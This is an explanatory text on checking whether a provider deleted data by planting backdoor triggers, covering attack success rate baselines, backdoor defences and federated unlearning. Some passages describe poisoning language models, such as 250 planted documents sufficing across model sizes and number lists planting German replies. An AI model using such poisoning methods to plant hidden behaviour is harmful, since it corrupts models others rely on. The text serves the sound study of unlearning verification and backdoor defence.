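Sommer and colleagues divided six datasets among 100 to 3,383 simulated users. In the main experiment, 5% of the users put triggers on half of their samples, so about 2.5% of the training data carried one. On CIFAR-10, each user had 120 images, of which 96 went into training. For a user who added triggers, about 48 of those 96 carried one, close to the 50 planted photographs in the running example.

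The table gives the average p and q. The last column, calculated from q, shows how many of 30 answers must be hits for a user to reject the claim that the data was deleted, with a false-alarm limit of 0.001.

| Dataset | Classes | p | q | Hits needed out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, handwritten digits | 10 | 95.60% | 10.98% | 10 |
| FEMNIST, digits grouped by writer | 10 | 99.98% | 8.48% | 9 |
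| CIFAR-10, photographs | 10 | 95.67% | 7.75% | 9 |
| ImageNet, photographs | 1,000 | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2 |
| AG News, news articles | 4 | 95.64% | 26.49% | 17 |
| 20News, newsgroup messages | 20 | 75.43% | 4.54% | 7 |

The required number of hits varies widely because q is close to the rate expected from random guessing, which is 25% on AG News but only 0.1% on ImageNet. Even on AG News, the gap between p and q is large enough that an average user can reliably tell with 30 queries whether the provider deleted their data.

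The triggers did little harm to the models. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 90.54% with the planted samples and 91.03% without them. On 20News, accuracy was slightly higher with them.

A user can run this check without other users taking part. When only one EMNIST user planted a trigger, 50 planted samples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 48.3% and a 3% chance of failing to detect that the data had not been deleted. With 100 samples, the ASR was 77.5% and the chance of a miss fell to about 4 in 100 million.

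### Why ordinary samples gave a weaker test

For comparison, Sommer and colleagues tried membership inference with 30 unaltered samples per user. They guessed that a sample had been in the training data whenever the model's confidence in its prediction exceeded a threshold. They replaced p with the share of training samples they guessed correctly, and q with the share of other samples they guessed wrongly.

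With the false-alarm rate limited to 0.001, this test failed to detect undeleted data 94.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% of the time on EMNIST. Raising the limit to 0.1 reduced these failures to 15.6% on CIFAR-10 and 84.9% on EMNIST, but the test could then wrongly flag up to one in ten honest providers.

The difference between the datasets reflects how much more accurate the models were on their training data than on new data. The EMNIST model was correct on 99.84% of its training samples and 98.99% of new ones, so its confidence gave little indication of which samples it had seen. On CIFAR-10 the gap was about eight percentage points. A trigger test doesn't depend on the gap between training and new data.

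The comparison shows that a user can learn little from simple queries about unaltered data, but it does not show that membership inference is always weak. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) used a stronger form of membership inference and found that several approximate unlearning methods left clear traces of the data they were supposed to remove. Their procedure reruns training and unlearning many times and uses the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data. Ordinary users lack this access.

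### Simulated deletion

In most of Athena's experiments, the model had never been trained on the "deleted" users' data. On every dataset except ImageNet, Sommer and colleagues set aside 20% of the users before training and measured q with those users' triggers. Retraining the model once for each deleted user would have been ideal, but it would have taken too much computation. For ImageNet, they trained on all users' data and measured q with newly generated triggers.

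The values of q therefore describe what happens after exact removal, and they are the right standard for judging whether a provider has achieved it. The experiments did not include approximate unlearning, so they do not show what p or q would be after it. Sommer and colleagues suggest that a provider could use triggers to evaluate approximate methods. But according to *SMS* (2025), a trigger test after approximate unlearning supports conclusions only about the planted samples, not the genuine ones.

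### Backdoor defences

A provider may remove backdoors for security reasons without intending to hide its use of anyone's data. To see whether this would spoil the test, Sommer and colleagues applied three standard defences to models still influenced by the planted samples.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs likely triggers and fine-tunes the model on inputs that contain them but have correct labels. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on a small set of clean samples, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. SPECTRE looks for training samples with unusual internal representations, discards them and retrains the model on the rest. The 2020 version of the study, *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested only Neural Cleanse.

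On CIFAR-10, with 5% of users marking half their samples, the results were:

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | p | q | Chance of missing non-deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54% | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Neural Cleanse | 90.92% | 75.90% | 10.99% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 88.72% | 74.94% | 9.60% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SPECTRE | 90.15% | 59.41% | 7.32% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

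All three defences weakened the response, but even with SPECTRE a user with average results would miss non-deletion less than once in 3,000 tests. The defences worked better when users marked a smaller share of their samples and worse when more users took part. These results cover only the defences available at the time, and Sommer and colleagues concede that a perfect one would make the test useless. But the user would notice this before requesting deletion, because the first estimate of p would be close to q. They could then try a less conspicuous trigger.

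Differentially private training can also weaken the test, because it caps each sample's contribution to every update and adds noise. In an EMNIST experiment with this kind of training, ten users who shared one trigger got an ASR of 10.8%, about the baseline rate. The ASR rose to 51.7% with 30 users and 87.7% with 50. A low ASR here results from the training procedure, which is designed to keep small groups of samples from having much influence, and is not a sign of evasion.

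### Users with unlucky triggers

The tiny error probabilities in the defence table are calculated from average values of p and q, but individual users can differ greatly from the average. Almost all users whose data stayed in the training set had an ASR close to 100%, but a few "deleted" users also had high rates, even though the model had never seen their triggers.

Sommer and colleagues think these users had picked triggers similar to those of users still in the training data, with the same target label. Image classifiers learn to treat slightly shifted or rotated pictures alike, so a model that links one pattern of pixels with "ship" may respond the same way to a similar pattern. If another user's four white pixels were almost in the same place as the first user's, the first user could still see 30 hits out of 30 after the provider had deleted their data.

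This explanation is plausible but incomplete. For EMNIST, Sommer and colleagues suggest that two triggers interfere if they share three of their four pixels. An EMNIST image has 784 pixels, so only about 2 in 10 million pairs of random triggers overlap this much. Even if all 1,000 users planted triggers, there would be 160,000 pairs of one deleted and one remaining user, and the expected number of such overlaps would be about 0.03. Yet a few deleted EMNIST users had high rates when many people took part. Either less similar triggers can also interfere, or there is another cause.

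The binomial calculation underestimates false alarms if it uses the average q for every user. If one in 100 users whose data was deleted had an unlucky trigger, about 1% of tests on honest providers would end in a false accusation, more than 20 times the 0.00045 calculated in the example. As in ownership tests, more queries would not lower this rate.

The variation between users also affects misses. When Sommer and colleagues took it into account, the chance that a single CIFAR-10 user would miss non-deletion was 3.8%, instead of the 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ calculated from the averages. They propose that users pool their results by averaging their values of p and q and combining their queries:

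| Dataset | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 2.1% | 0.01% | below 0.001% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.8% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| ImageNet | 0.04% | 0.004% | below 0.001% |
| AG News | 8.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% |

The percentages are the chances of failing to detect that a provider kept the data. Pooling lowers these chances because two or three users are unlikely to all have triggers that work badly or collide with someone else's.

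Sommer and colleagues also recommend pooling as a protection against false accusations, but the published percentages do not measure how well it protects. That depends on how the users estimated q. Suppose a provider has deleted the data of three users, one of whom has an unlucky trigger. That user gets 30 hits out of 30 and the other two get three each, for a total of 36 out of 90. If all three tried their own triggers before uploading and found the same rates, their average q is 40%. The pooled test then needs just over 50 hits to reject deletion, so the provider passes. If they estimated q with fresh triggers instead, they would probably put it at about 10%. The cut-off would then be 20 hits, and all three would wrongly accuse the provider.

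Trying a trigger before upload is an incomplete safeguard because it reveals only collisions with data already in the model. Another option is the ranking method that Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend for proving data use. With 1,000 candidate triggers, the chance of falsely accusing a provider that had retrained the model without the user's data would be at most one in 1,000, even if some of the triggers were unlucky. But at 30 queries per trigger, the test would take 30,000 queries.

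False alarms also become more likely when many people test the same provider. If 1,000 users independently ran the test from the example on an honest provider, the chance that at least one would get a false alarm is about 36%. Regulators could face the same problem. In the audit model that Lin and colleagues analyse, an inspector runs several tests and declares a violation if any of them fails. An inspector who used triggers this way would need a stricter limit for each test or would have to judge the results together.

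### What users have to take on trust

Athena does not assume that a provider is honest about deletion, but it relies on several conditions that a user cannot fully check. The most important is that the provider uses the same model to answer everyone. A provider that recognised the user could give them different answers, so Sommer and colleagues require anonymous queries. Anonymity is difficult when a service requires a login, although users can ask others to send queries for them.

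The test also covers only the model behind the service. The provider may still store the photographs or use them in another model that the user can't query. The user has to know which model was trained on the data, since a low ASR from a model that never used it is not evidence of deletion.

Users can take part only if they can alter their data before the provider gets it and have at least a few dozen samples. This excludes anyone who learns only afterwards that a company has collected their pictures. For such cases, Sommer and colleagues suggest that an authority such as the US Federal Trade Commission recruit volunteers and give them software for planting triggers. If Clearview AI collected the marked photographs from social media, the volunteers could request deletion and test whether the company complied. The result would be evidence of how the company handles deletion requests in general,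 provided it could not tell the volunteers from other people.

An outside authority may also need a reason to trust the user. A user who wants to discredit a provider could lie about how often the trigger worked, or search for a pattern that makes the model predict a particular label and claim to have planted it. The authority could prevent this by recording a commitment to the trigger and target label before the user uploads the data, and by sending the queries itself.

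These precautions do not make the test secure against a determined provider. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a provider can pass tests of this kind while its model is still influenced by the data the provider was supposed to remove.

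## What else can raise or lower the attack success rate?

Researchers who design unlearning algorithms also use the ASR, usually to benchmark their own methods. Because they control the whole experiment, they can look for causes of a low rate that a user with 30 queries could not detect, and several of these causes are unrelated to deletion.

### A score for unlearning algorithms

The practice is especially common in federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals or banks, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the results:

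w_new = Σ pᵢ · wᵢ

Here wᵢ are the parameters that client i sends back, and pᵢ is that client's share of the training data. If a client leaves and wants its influence removed, the exact solution is to repeat all the rounds without it. The other clients would have to take part again, so most proposals are approximate.

Such proposals are hard to score with ordinary data. If all clients hold similar photographs, a model trained without one client's data may do about as well on that client's photographs as a model trained with it. Planted triggers make the client distinctive. *Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022) used a design that many later studies share. It planted triggers in one client's data, trained the shared model, removed the client and compared the ASR with that of a retrained model.

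In their method, the departing client first reverses its own training. It searches for parameters w that make its loss Fᵢ as large as possible while staying close to a reference model:

maximise Fᵢ(w) subject to ‖w − w_ref‖ ≤ δ

The reference model w_ref is the average of the other clients' models, and the limit δ stops the search from producing a useless random model. The remaining clients then repair the result with a few ordinary training rounds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one repair round gave 95.3% accuracy on ordinary images and an ASR of 11.38%. Retraining took more than five rounds to reach similar values.

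These backdoors used much more triggered data than a single user could plant. With five clients, 66% of the departing client's images carried the trigger, which is about 13% of all the training data. In the main Athena experiments, about 2.5% of the data carried triggers, and these were spread over many users.

Halimi and colleagues also tried a mark without false labels: they mirrored 66% of the client's images and kept the correct labels. They had to leave out CIFAR-10 because a retrained model already classified 71.14% of mirrored photographs correctly, about the same share as for normal ones. Models trained with and without the client therefore differed too little for the test to be useful.

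*Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), another early study, used backdoors to judge how completely a model had forgotten. The client pairs the data it wants removed with meaningless labels generated by untrained models, then trains the shared model on these pairs to overwrite what it learned before. If the images carry triggers, this training teaches the model to associate the trigger with other labels, which almost guarantees a low ASR.

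By 2024, the ASR had become a standard score. *SoK* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) covers about 50 papers on federated unlearning and lists 15 that measured the ASR of a backdoor. It also notes that the field had no common benchmark, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

A departing client can also use markers other than planted triggers. *VeriFi* (2022) compared seven unlearning methods and five verification methods, and its experiments favoured a new marker called vEM. Using vEM requires no tampering with the training process and no access to the model's parameters, and it creates no new security risk. The most promising combination paired vEM with an unlearning method that shrinks the departing client's updates and enlarges those of the other clients. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) calls *VeriFi* pioneering but notes that it offers no privacy guarantees.

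### The rate for a model that never saw the trigger

An ASR of 11.38% could mean that a backdoor is gone or that much of it remains, depending on which images the researchers tested. The expected ASR is easy to calculate for a ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy that has never seen the trigger and ignores it.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 triggered photographs, 100 from each class, and the target label is "ship". The model recognises 90 of the 100 ships. It misclassifies 90 of the other 900 photographs, and if these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers available for each photograph, ten of them are "ship". The model therefore answers "ship" 100 times:

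- With ships in the test set, the ASR is 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- Without ships, it is 10 / 900 ≈ 1.1%.

In general, for K equally common classes and accuracy a, the second rate is (1 − a) / (K − 1). The first rate is 1/K at any accuracy, because each ship the model misses is balanced by another photograph it mistakes for a ship. A baseline of 10% in a ten-class problem therefore doesn't mean that the model is guessing.

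Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. If a third of the 90 errors were predictions of "ship", perhaps because the model confuses ships with aeroplanes, the rate excluding ship images would be 3.3%. A retrained model gives the right baseline for the chosen target class.

Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, illustrate how much the choice of baseline matters. One of their five clients added a white 3×3 square to MNIST digits and labelled them all "9". To remove this client, they gave each parameter θᵢ of the shared model a score:

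score(θᵢ) = (curvature of the loss on the client's data / curvature of the loss on all data)²

Curvature here means the second derivative of the loss with respect to θᵢ. A high score marks a parameter that matters unusually much for the client's data. They reset the highest-scoring parameters in each layer to their values before training, then measured both the ASR and how many triggered digits got their true label. The averages over 20 runs were:

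| Model | ASR | Triggered digits given their true label |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| After the reset | 10.14% | 57.41% |
| Retrained | 0.11% | 99.14% |

Balordi and colleagues set "near-random guessing", or about 10%, as the goal for the ASR. The reset met this goal almost exactly, but its ASR was about 90 times the retrained model's. The retrained model's ASR was close to the 0.10% that the formula gives for an accuracy of 99.14% when the test set contains no nines. The correct target was therefore near 0.1%, and 10% would have been right only if the test set had included nines. The reset's ASR also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.35 percentage points.

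The last column shows a further problem that the ASR alone does not reveal. After the reset, the planted answer and the true label together account for only about 68% of the triggered digits, so roughly a third get some other wrong label. Either the square still disrupts the model or the reset damaged its ability to read digits in general. Accuracy on the same digits without the square would help to tell which.

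The rate of 11.38% from the earlier study is ambiguous for the same reason. At 95.3% accuracy, the baseline would be about 10% with nines in the test set and about 0.5% without them. The result can still be interpreted because Halimi and colleagues also retrained a model and found a similar attack success rate.

### Why zero is the wrong goal

Many evaluations treat a lower ASR as better, with no lower limit, and Jeong and colleagues write that successful unlearning brings it to zero. But unlearning aims to reproduce a model trained without the planted photographs, and that model would still mistake some pictures for ships.

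A rate clearly below the retrained model's suggests suppression instead of removal. In the example without ships, the retrained model would answer "ship" about ten times in 900 queries. If each answer is independent, the chance of it never answering "ship" is about 1 in 23,000. A model that never gives this answer has probably learned to avoid "ship" whenever the four pixels appear. This avoidance is a trace of the planted photographs, because training without them would not teach a model to treat the pixels specially. Methods that raise the loss on planted samples can push a model this far, since the loss keeps growing as the planted answer becomes less likely.

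Thirty queries are too few to reliably detect a baseline attack success rate of 1.1%. At that rate, a properly retrained model would produce no hits in 72% of such tests.

Photographs of real ships make the ASR harder to interpret, but they are useful as a separate check. A retrained model should recognise about 90% of them with or without the trigger. If the unlearned model recognises ordinary ships but fails to recognise those with the trigger, it is suppressing the planted answer.

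The attack success rate (ASR) can also fall to zero because the model can no longer recognise the target class. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested an extreme version of this by replacing the model's internal representation of every input with one neutral average. The ASR fell to exactly zero, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 9.8%, about the level of guessing, and the model no longer recognised any images of the target class.

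### The rate does not count the samples removed

Even with the right baseline, a halfway drop in ASR does not mean that half the planted samples are gone. Sommer and colleagues randomly removed different shares of the planted samples, across users, from the CIFAR-10 training data and trained a model on the remaining data.

| Planted samples removed | Left per user, on average | ASR | Baseline rate |
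|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | 95.67% | 7.75% |
| 10% | 43 | 95.20% | 11.47% |
| 30% | 34 | 92.97% | 8.73% |
| 50% | 24 | 80.55% | 7.81% |
| 70% | 14 | 25.15% | 9.41% |
| 90% | 5 | 10.12% | 9.83% |

Removing the first 30% lowered the ASR by less than three percentage points, but removing 70% instead of 50% lowered it by 55 points. The model seems to need a minimum number of examples to learn the rule about the pixels, after which more examples add little. Li, Eichler and colleagues found a similar jump with invisible text marks, between 30 and 40 marked blog posts.

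The bottom row matters most for anyone checking a deletion, because it shows that a company could keep a tenth of the planted samples and still pass. The model in that row had trained on about five planted photographs per user, yet its ASR was only 0.29 percentage points above the baseline. Distinguishing these two rates would take more than 60,000 queries, even with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss. The baseline varied between 7.75% and 11.47% across the six models, so even that many queries would not show whether the remaining photographs caused the difference.

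The top of the table has the opposite problem. A company that tried in good faith to remove the planted samples but removed only 30%, perhaps because its deletion tool missed the rest, would look almost the same as one that removed none.

SPECTRE, the defence that discards suspicious samples, usually found 40% to 60% of the planted samples, and the ASR afterwards was 59.41%. Interpolating between the table's rows for 50% and 70% suggests that random removal of about 58% would have had the same effect. It would therefore have been impossible to tell from the ASR alone whether this defence had been applied or a deletion request had been partly completed.

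The attack success rate also does not measure everything the model learned from a planted sample. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) argue in *Forgetting to Witness* that a backdoor check cannot prove that the model has forgotten the sample's features other than the trigger, such as the cat in a planted cat photograph.

### How the rate can fall without a deletion

Companies often continue to train a model as new data comes in. The new data lacks the trigger, so this training doesn't reinforce the planted rule and may overwrite it. Sommer and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for four more passes over 3,840 new, unaltered photographs, a tenth of the size of the original training set. The ASR fell only slightly, and less than it did under the backdoor defences they tested. They acknowledge that longer training on more data could weaken the trigger's effect further, and recommend that users test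 soon after the deletion request. Users can also upload new planted samples to keep the ASR high.

Fading is harder to avoid in federated learning, where most unlearning methods include additional training rounds. Jeong and colleagues warn that simple backdoors can disappear during these rounds, so researchers may credit an unlearning algorithm with a drop in attack success that would have happened anyway. Some servers also combine client updates using a median or trimmed average to limit the effect of faulty clients. This can remove much of the backdoor's influence during the original training, before any deletion request.

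An experiment by Balordi and colleagues shows how much the extra training can contribute. They compared their targeted reset with a reset of the same number of randomly chosen parameters, on CIFAR-10 clients that each held one class that no other client had. Without further training, the targeted reset gave a better balance between forgetting and accuracy. After one pass of retraining the reset parameters, the random reset did almost as well. They concluded that this retraining was a dominant factor. The experiment measured accuracy on the removed client's data instead of an ASR, but readers of a trigger benchmark that reports only the final model could also misjudge which step caused the change.

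Distillation, which trains a new "student" model to imitate an older "teacher", can also remove a trigger response. Jeong and colleagues describe a method in which the server first subtracts the departing client's stored updates from the shared model, then trains the damaged model to imitate the original on unlabelled data. Because this data contains no triggers, the student isn't trained on the teacher's responses to them and doesn't learn the backdoor. But the teacher did train on the departing client's data, and Balordi and colleagues warn that students often inherit signs of which samples their teacher trained on. The ASR can therefore fall to the baseline while the student still inherits other influence from the client's data.

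Some backdoor defences can lower the ASR much further than the three that Sommer and colleagues tried, yet still leave the backdoor in place. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined models that had a low ASR after recent defences. A few passes of further training, on data with only a few planted samples, brought the ASR back above 80% in most cases. The same training mostly failed to produce a high ASR in clean models, so the defended models had evidently kept something of the old rule that made it quick to relearn.

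This difference could serve as an additional check on unlearning. If the response returns much faster than a retrained model can learn it, unlearning probably only suppressed it. However, the check requires training copies of the model, and a negative result would rule out only a backdoor that this amount of training can revive.

Noise added for privacy can keep the ASR low from the start, as it did for small groups of users in the EMNIST experiment with differentially private training. Some unlearning methods also add noise to the finished model. Jeong and colleagues describe one, FedRecovery, that does this to make the unlearned model hard to distinguish from a retrained one. The noise may weaken the model's response to a trigger along with its other predictions, so evaluators need to compare a fall in the ASR with changes in ordinary accuracy.

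A developer may also transform the data before training for practical reasons. Halving a photograph's resolution by averaging blocks of four pixels turns a white trigger pixel among three mid-grey neighbours into a slightly lighter grey. Cropping can cut the trigger off, and mirroring moves it to the other side. To allow for different picture sizes on ImageNet, Sommer and colleagues marked four points on a 32×32 grid and stretched the grid to fit each picture, so each point became a patch of 7×7 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide.

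If the company transforms the data before training, the user usually sees a weak response in the first test, before requesting deletion. A change between the first and second tests is more misleading. If the company starts to blur or compress incoming queries, the user's four pixels may no longer reach the model intact. The ASR then falls even though the company has neither deleted any data nor changed the model.

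*InstantForget* carries this possibility furthest, because it removes the response at prediction time and leaves all the model's weights unchanged. For each input, the program takes the model's internal representation h, a list of 512 numbers in the main experiments, and measures how unusual it is:

s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average representation of ordinary images and Σ describes how these representations vary. The program sets a threshold for s(h) that flags about one ordinary image in ten. If s(h) exceeds the threshold, the program replaces h with the average representation of images outside the target class. The model's last layer then classifies this average, so the model no longer gives the planted answer.

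Yu tested the method on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of trigger, and the average ASR fell from 99.5% to 7.1%. The filter recognised 92.6% of the triggered images, so the remaining ASR is about what we would expect if nearly all the missed images still produced the planted answer. Results depended on the trigger and the model. The ASR was still 27.7% for a trigger that slightly warps the image, and the filter missed most triggered images on two of eight network designs.

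The filter leaves the weights unchanged, so every training sample still has the same influence on them. Switching off the filter would restore the 99.5% attack success rate. The method was designed as a defence against attacks and is not presented as a way to delete data, but a user who can only send queries would see the rate fall as much as they would expect after a deletion. Accuracy also fell, from 95.4% to 89.2% on ordinary images and from 96.9% to 84.7% on those of the target class, which might suggest to the user that the data was not deleted.

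### How other samples change a trigger's strength

The ASR also depends on samples that have no trigger, but exactly how is not settled. For example, a backdoor's strength might depend on the number of planted samples or on their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports evidence that it depends on the number. In language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 planted documents worked about equally well, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

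*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports the opposite for another kind of planted behaviour. In its fine-tuning experiment, 2,000 planted samples among 3,000 clean ones were as effective as 4,000 among 6,000, which its authors interpret as evidence that the share of planted samples matters. This comparison could also reflect saturation, as in the top rows of the CIFAR-10 table, where adding planted samples made almost no difference.

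Whether the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the number of planted samples or their share of the training data affects how to interpret a second test. Suppose a company ignores a deletion request, doubles its training data and trains a new model. The ASR should stay about the same if the number matters, but it could fall sharply if the share matters. The user might then wrongly conclude that the company had deleted the samples.

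Clean samples can also make a trigger stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke and colleagues found that planted samples that have little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean samples of the same kind. In one experiment, they used lists of numbers to plant the behaviour of answering in German. A model fine-tuned only on the planted lists never answered in German. Adding more clean lists to the same planted ones strengthened the effect. When the size of the training set was fixed, the effect was strongest at an intermediate mixture and almost absent when the lists were all clean or all planted.

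The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is that clean samples provide contrast. A simple regression shows the idea:

planted behaviour = a · task + b · trigger

In a set that contains only planted samples, the task and the trigger always occur together. Any weights a (on the task) and b (on the trigger) that add up to 1 fit the data, and the usual bias towards small parameters may lead the model to associate the behaviour mostly with the task. Clean samples show the same task without the trigger or the behaviour. This pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1, so the model learns to respond to the trigger. Consistent with this, the effect was strongest when the clean samples closely matched the planted ones in task and format, and unrelated data weakened it.

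The influence of a planted sample therefore depends on what else is in the training set. If a company removed only the matching clean samples, the ASR could fall while every planted sample stayed. In a set made up mostly of planted samples, removing some of them might raise the ASR. These are inferences from experiments that added and mixed data rather than deleting it. They matter most when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small, uniform dataset. They matter less for an image classifier trained on 50,000 photographs, because plenty of those photographs lack the four-pixel trigger.

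Photographs with the same four pixels and correct labels can also weaken a trigger if they enter the training set, because they contradict the planted rule. The defence Neural Cleanse works this way. Deleting those photographs later could let the response return. Similar triggers from other users can also raise the attack success rate, as in the collisions that affected some Athena users.

### Controls for a sound reading

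No single measurement can exclude all these causes, but four comparisons exclude most of them:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| ASR before removal | The trigger never worked, for example because of privacy noise, robust averaging or image resizing |
| ASR of a retrained model | The rate looks low but is above the proper baseline, or is so low that it suggests suppression |
| ASR of an unused trigger on the same model | The model gives the target answer to any unfamiliar pattern, or has stopped giving it altogether |
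| ASR after the same continued training, without the deletion step | The response faded because of later training |

All four need the same test images, excluding the target class. The last control also needs the same additional data and number of training steps as the unlearned model. That data must exclude the planted samples, which would otherwise keep reinforcing the trigger and make unlearning look more effective than it was.

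Suppose a researcher removes a client from a federated model and then runs ten repair rounds. The measurements might look like this:

| Model and trigger | ASR |
|---|---|
| Original model, planted trigger | 96% |
| Unlearned model after ten repair rounds, planted trigger | 20% |
| Original model after the same ten rounds, planted trigger | 60% |
| Retrained model, planted trigger | 1% |
| Unlearned model after ten repair rounds, unused trigger | 1% |

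The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 76 percentage points. Continued training alone accounts for 36 of them, which leaves 40 for the unlearning step. The unlearned model's ASR is still 19 points above the retrained model's. The result for the unused trigger shows that this gap is not a general reaction to strange patterns. The ASR is not proportional to the number of planted samples, so a 19-point gap does not mean that 19% of them still have influence. Because training involves chance, the researcher should repeat the whole comparison several times.

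A user outside the company can measure the ASR before removal and try an unused trigger, but cannot retrain the company's model or control its later training. A second planted trigger could partly replace these missing controls. The user would put two triggers with different target labels into separate batches of photographs, check that both work, and ask the company to delete only one batch. If the ASR then fell for both triggers, the likely cause would be something that affected the whole model, such as continued training, a defence or a filter on queries. If it fell only for the trigger in the deleted batch, the company probably treated that batch differently. The comparison fails if the company responds by deleting everything the user ever uploaded, because the ASR would then fall for both triggers for a legitimate reason.

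## If the trigger is gone, are the ordinary samples gone too?

If the ASR has fallen to the baseline and the user has ruled out filters, backdoor defences and later training, the company has probably done something about the planted photographs. Whether it also removed the influence of the 50 untouched ones depends on how it carried out the deletion.

If the company retrained from scratch without any of the 100 photographs, the inference holds, because the new model never trained on either group. *SMS* says trigger tests suit exact unlearning because retraining deletes planted and genuine samples from the dataset together. Testing for the trigger therefore shows whether the company ran a procedure that also removes the dog photographs, though not how the model recognises dogs.

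The guarantee holds only if the company leaves the entire forget set out of training. Suppose it trains separate sub-models on separate shards, with the planted photographs in one shard and the untouched ones in another. If it retrains only the first sub-model, without the planted photographs, the trigger stops working, but the untouched photographs still influence the second sub-model.

The planted response can also remain after the ordinary samples are gone. In one experiment, *SMS* retrained models without certain genuine samples but kept the planted ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the planted response 100% of the time both before and after the removal. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the rate was 93.27% before and 93.12% after. A user who relied on the trigger would have wrongly accused the company of keeping photographs it had removed.

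Approximate unlearning starts from a model that both groups have already shaped, and nothing forces it to affect them equally.

### Different speeds on MNIST

In *TAPE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tracked planted and genuine samples during approximate unlearning on MNIST. When the model's accuracy on the planted samples, measured against their planted labels, had fallen to 0%, it still classified around 80% of the genuine forget set correctly. They concluded that losing a trigger can verify only that the planted samples were unlearned.

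The model's accuracy was around 80% both on the deleted digits and on test images, which it had never trained on, so the 80% doesn't show that the deleted digits still influenced it. In the study's main experiments, an ordinary MNIST model reached 99.14% on test images. A model retrained without the forget set would therefore probably classify about 99% of the deleted digits correctly, because the 3s written by other people would teach it to recognise the deleted 3s.

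| | Planted samples | Genuine forget set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the trigger stopped working | 0% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Expected after retraining | near 0% | about 99% | about 99% |

On the genuine samples, the unlearned model was about 19 percentage points less accurate than a retrained model. It had become worse at reading digits in general. Lowering its accuracy on the forget set further would have made it even less like a retrained model.

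The experiment shows that the two responses change at different speeds. A company that stops unlearning when the trigger fails therefore has no reason to assume that the model now responds to the genuine samples as if it had never trained on them. But the figures don't measure how much the genuine samples still influenced the model, and a model can keep traces of them that don't show up in its accuracy.

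Wang and colleagues also applied an existing trigger test to 20 deleted CIFAR-10 images that carried no trigger. It scored 0%, while their own method, which is designed to reconstruct deleted samples from changes in the model's outputs, scored 97.44%. Because the images carried no trigger, the trigger test had no planted response to detect and would have scored 0% whether or not the images had been deleted.

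### What retraining leaves in place

Measuring leftover influence requires knowing how a model would treat the genuine samples if it had never trained on them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, trained a federated model on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, then retrained it three times without one client. The original model correctly classified 99.37% of that client's images, and the retrained models still classified 79% to 80% of them correctly.

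A perfect deletion can thus leave the model's answers to most of the deleted photographs unchanged. Wei and colleagues explain this with information theory. They write I(Φ; D) for the mutual information between the model's parameters Φ and a dataset D, which is roughly how much the data determines about the parameters. With D_u for the forget set and D_r for the retain set, the difference between the original and the retrained model is

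I(Φ; D_r, D_u) − I(Φ; D_r) = I(Φ; D_u | D_r)

The right-hand side is what the forget set adds once the retain set is known. They split it into two parts:

I(Φ; D_u | D_r) = unique information from D_u + synergy between D_u and D_r

Unique information comes only from the forget set, such as the odd angle of one photograph. Synergy is what a model can learn only from both sets together. The overlap is information that either set could supply, such as the usual shape of a dog's ears. It doesn't appear in the difference because the retrained model learns it from the retain set. Wei and colleagues conclude that unlearning should leave the overlap alone. Removing it would make the model less accurate and would mostly hurt the remaining clients whose data resembles the deleted data. The model would also relearn it as soon as training continued.

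They then argue that synergy is small enough to ignore, and this step is weaker. It uses an approximation for the change in parameters:

Φ_retrained − Φ_original ≈ H⁻¹ · Δ

Δ collects the gradients of the deleted samples, and H is the curvature of the loss on the retain set. Wei and colleagues attribute the synergy mainly to terms that this approximation omits. But H depends on the retain set, so the deleted and retained samples already interact in the leading term. Synergy may be substantial for triggers in particular. In fine-tuning experiments by Clarke and colleagues, planted samples that had no effect alone created a backdoor when combined with clean samples.

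The case for leaving the overlap alone follows from using a retrained model as the standard and doesn't depend on this step. It also rules out accuracy on the whole forget set as a simple measure of success, because a retrained model may have equally high accuracy there.

### Sorting the samples by memorisation score

To find the samples whose treatment should change, Wei and colleagues give each one a memorisation score:

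mem(x, y) = Pr[ original model gives y ] − average over J retrained models of Pr[ retrained model gives y ]

Here x is a genuine sample from the forget set, y is its correct label, and J is 3 in the experiments. A typical dog photograph might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because the model can learn to recognise it from other dog photographs. A dog photographed from behind in a raincoat might score 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. The model classifies that photograph correctly almost entirely because it trained on it.

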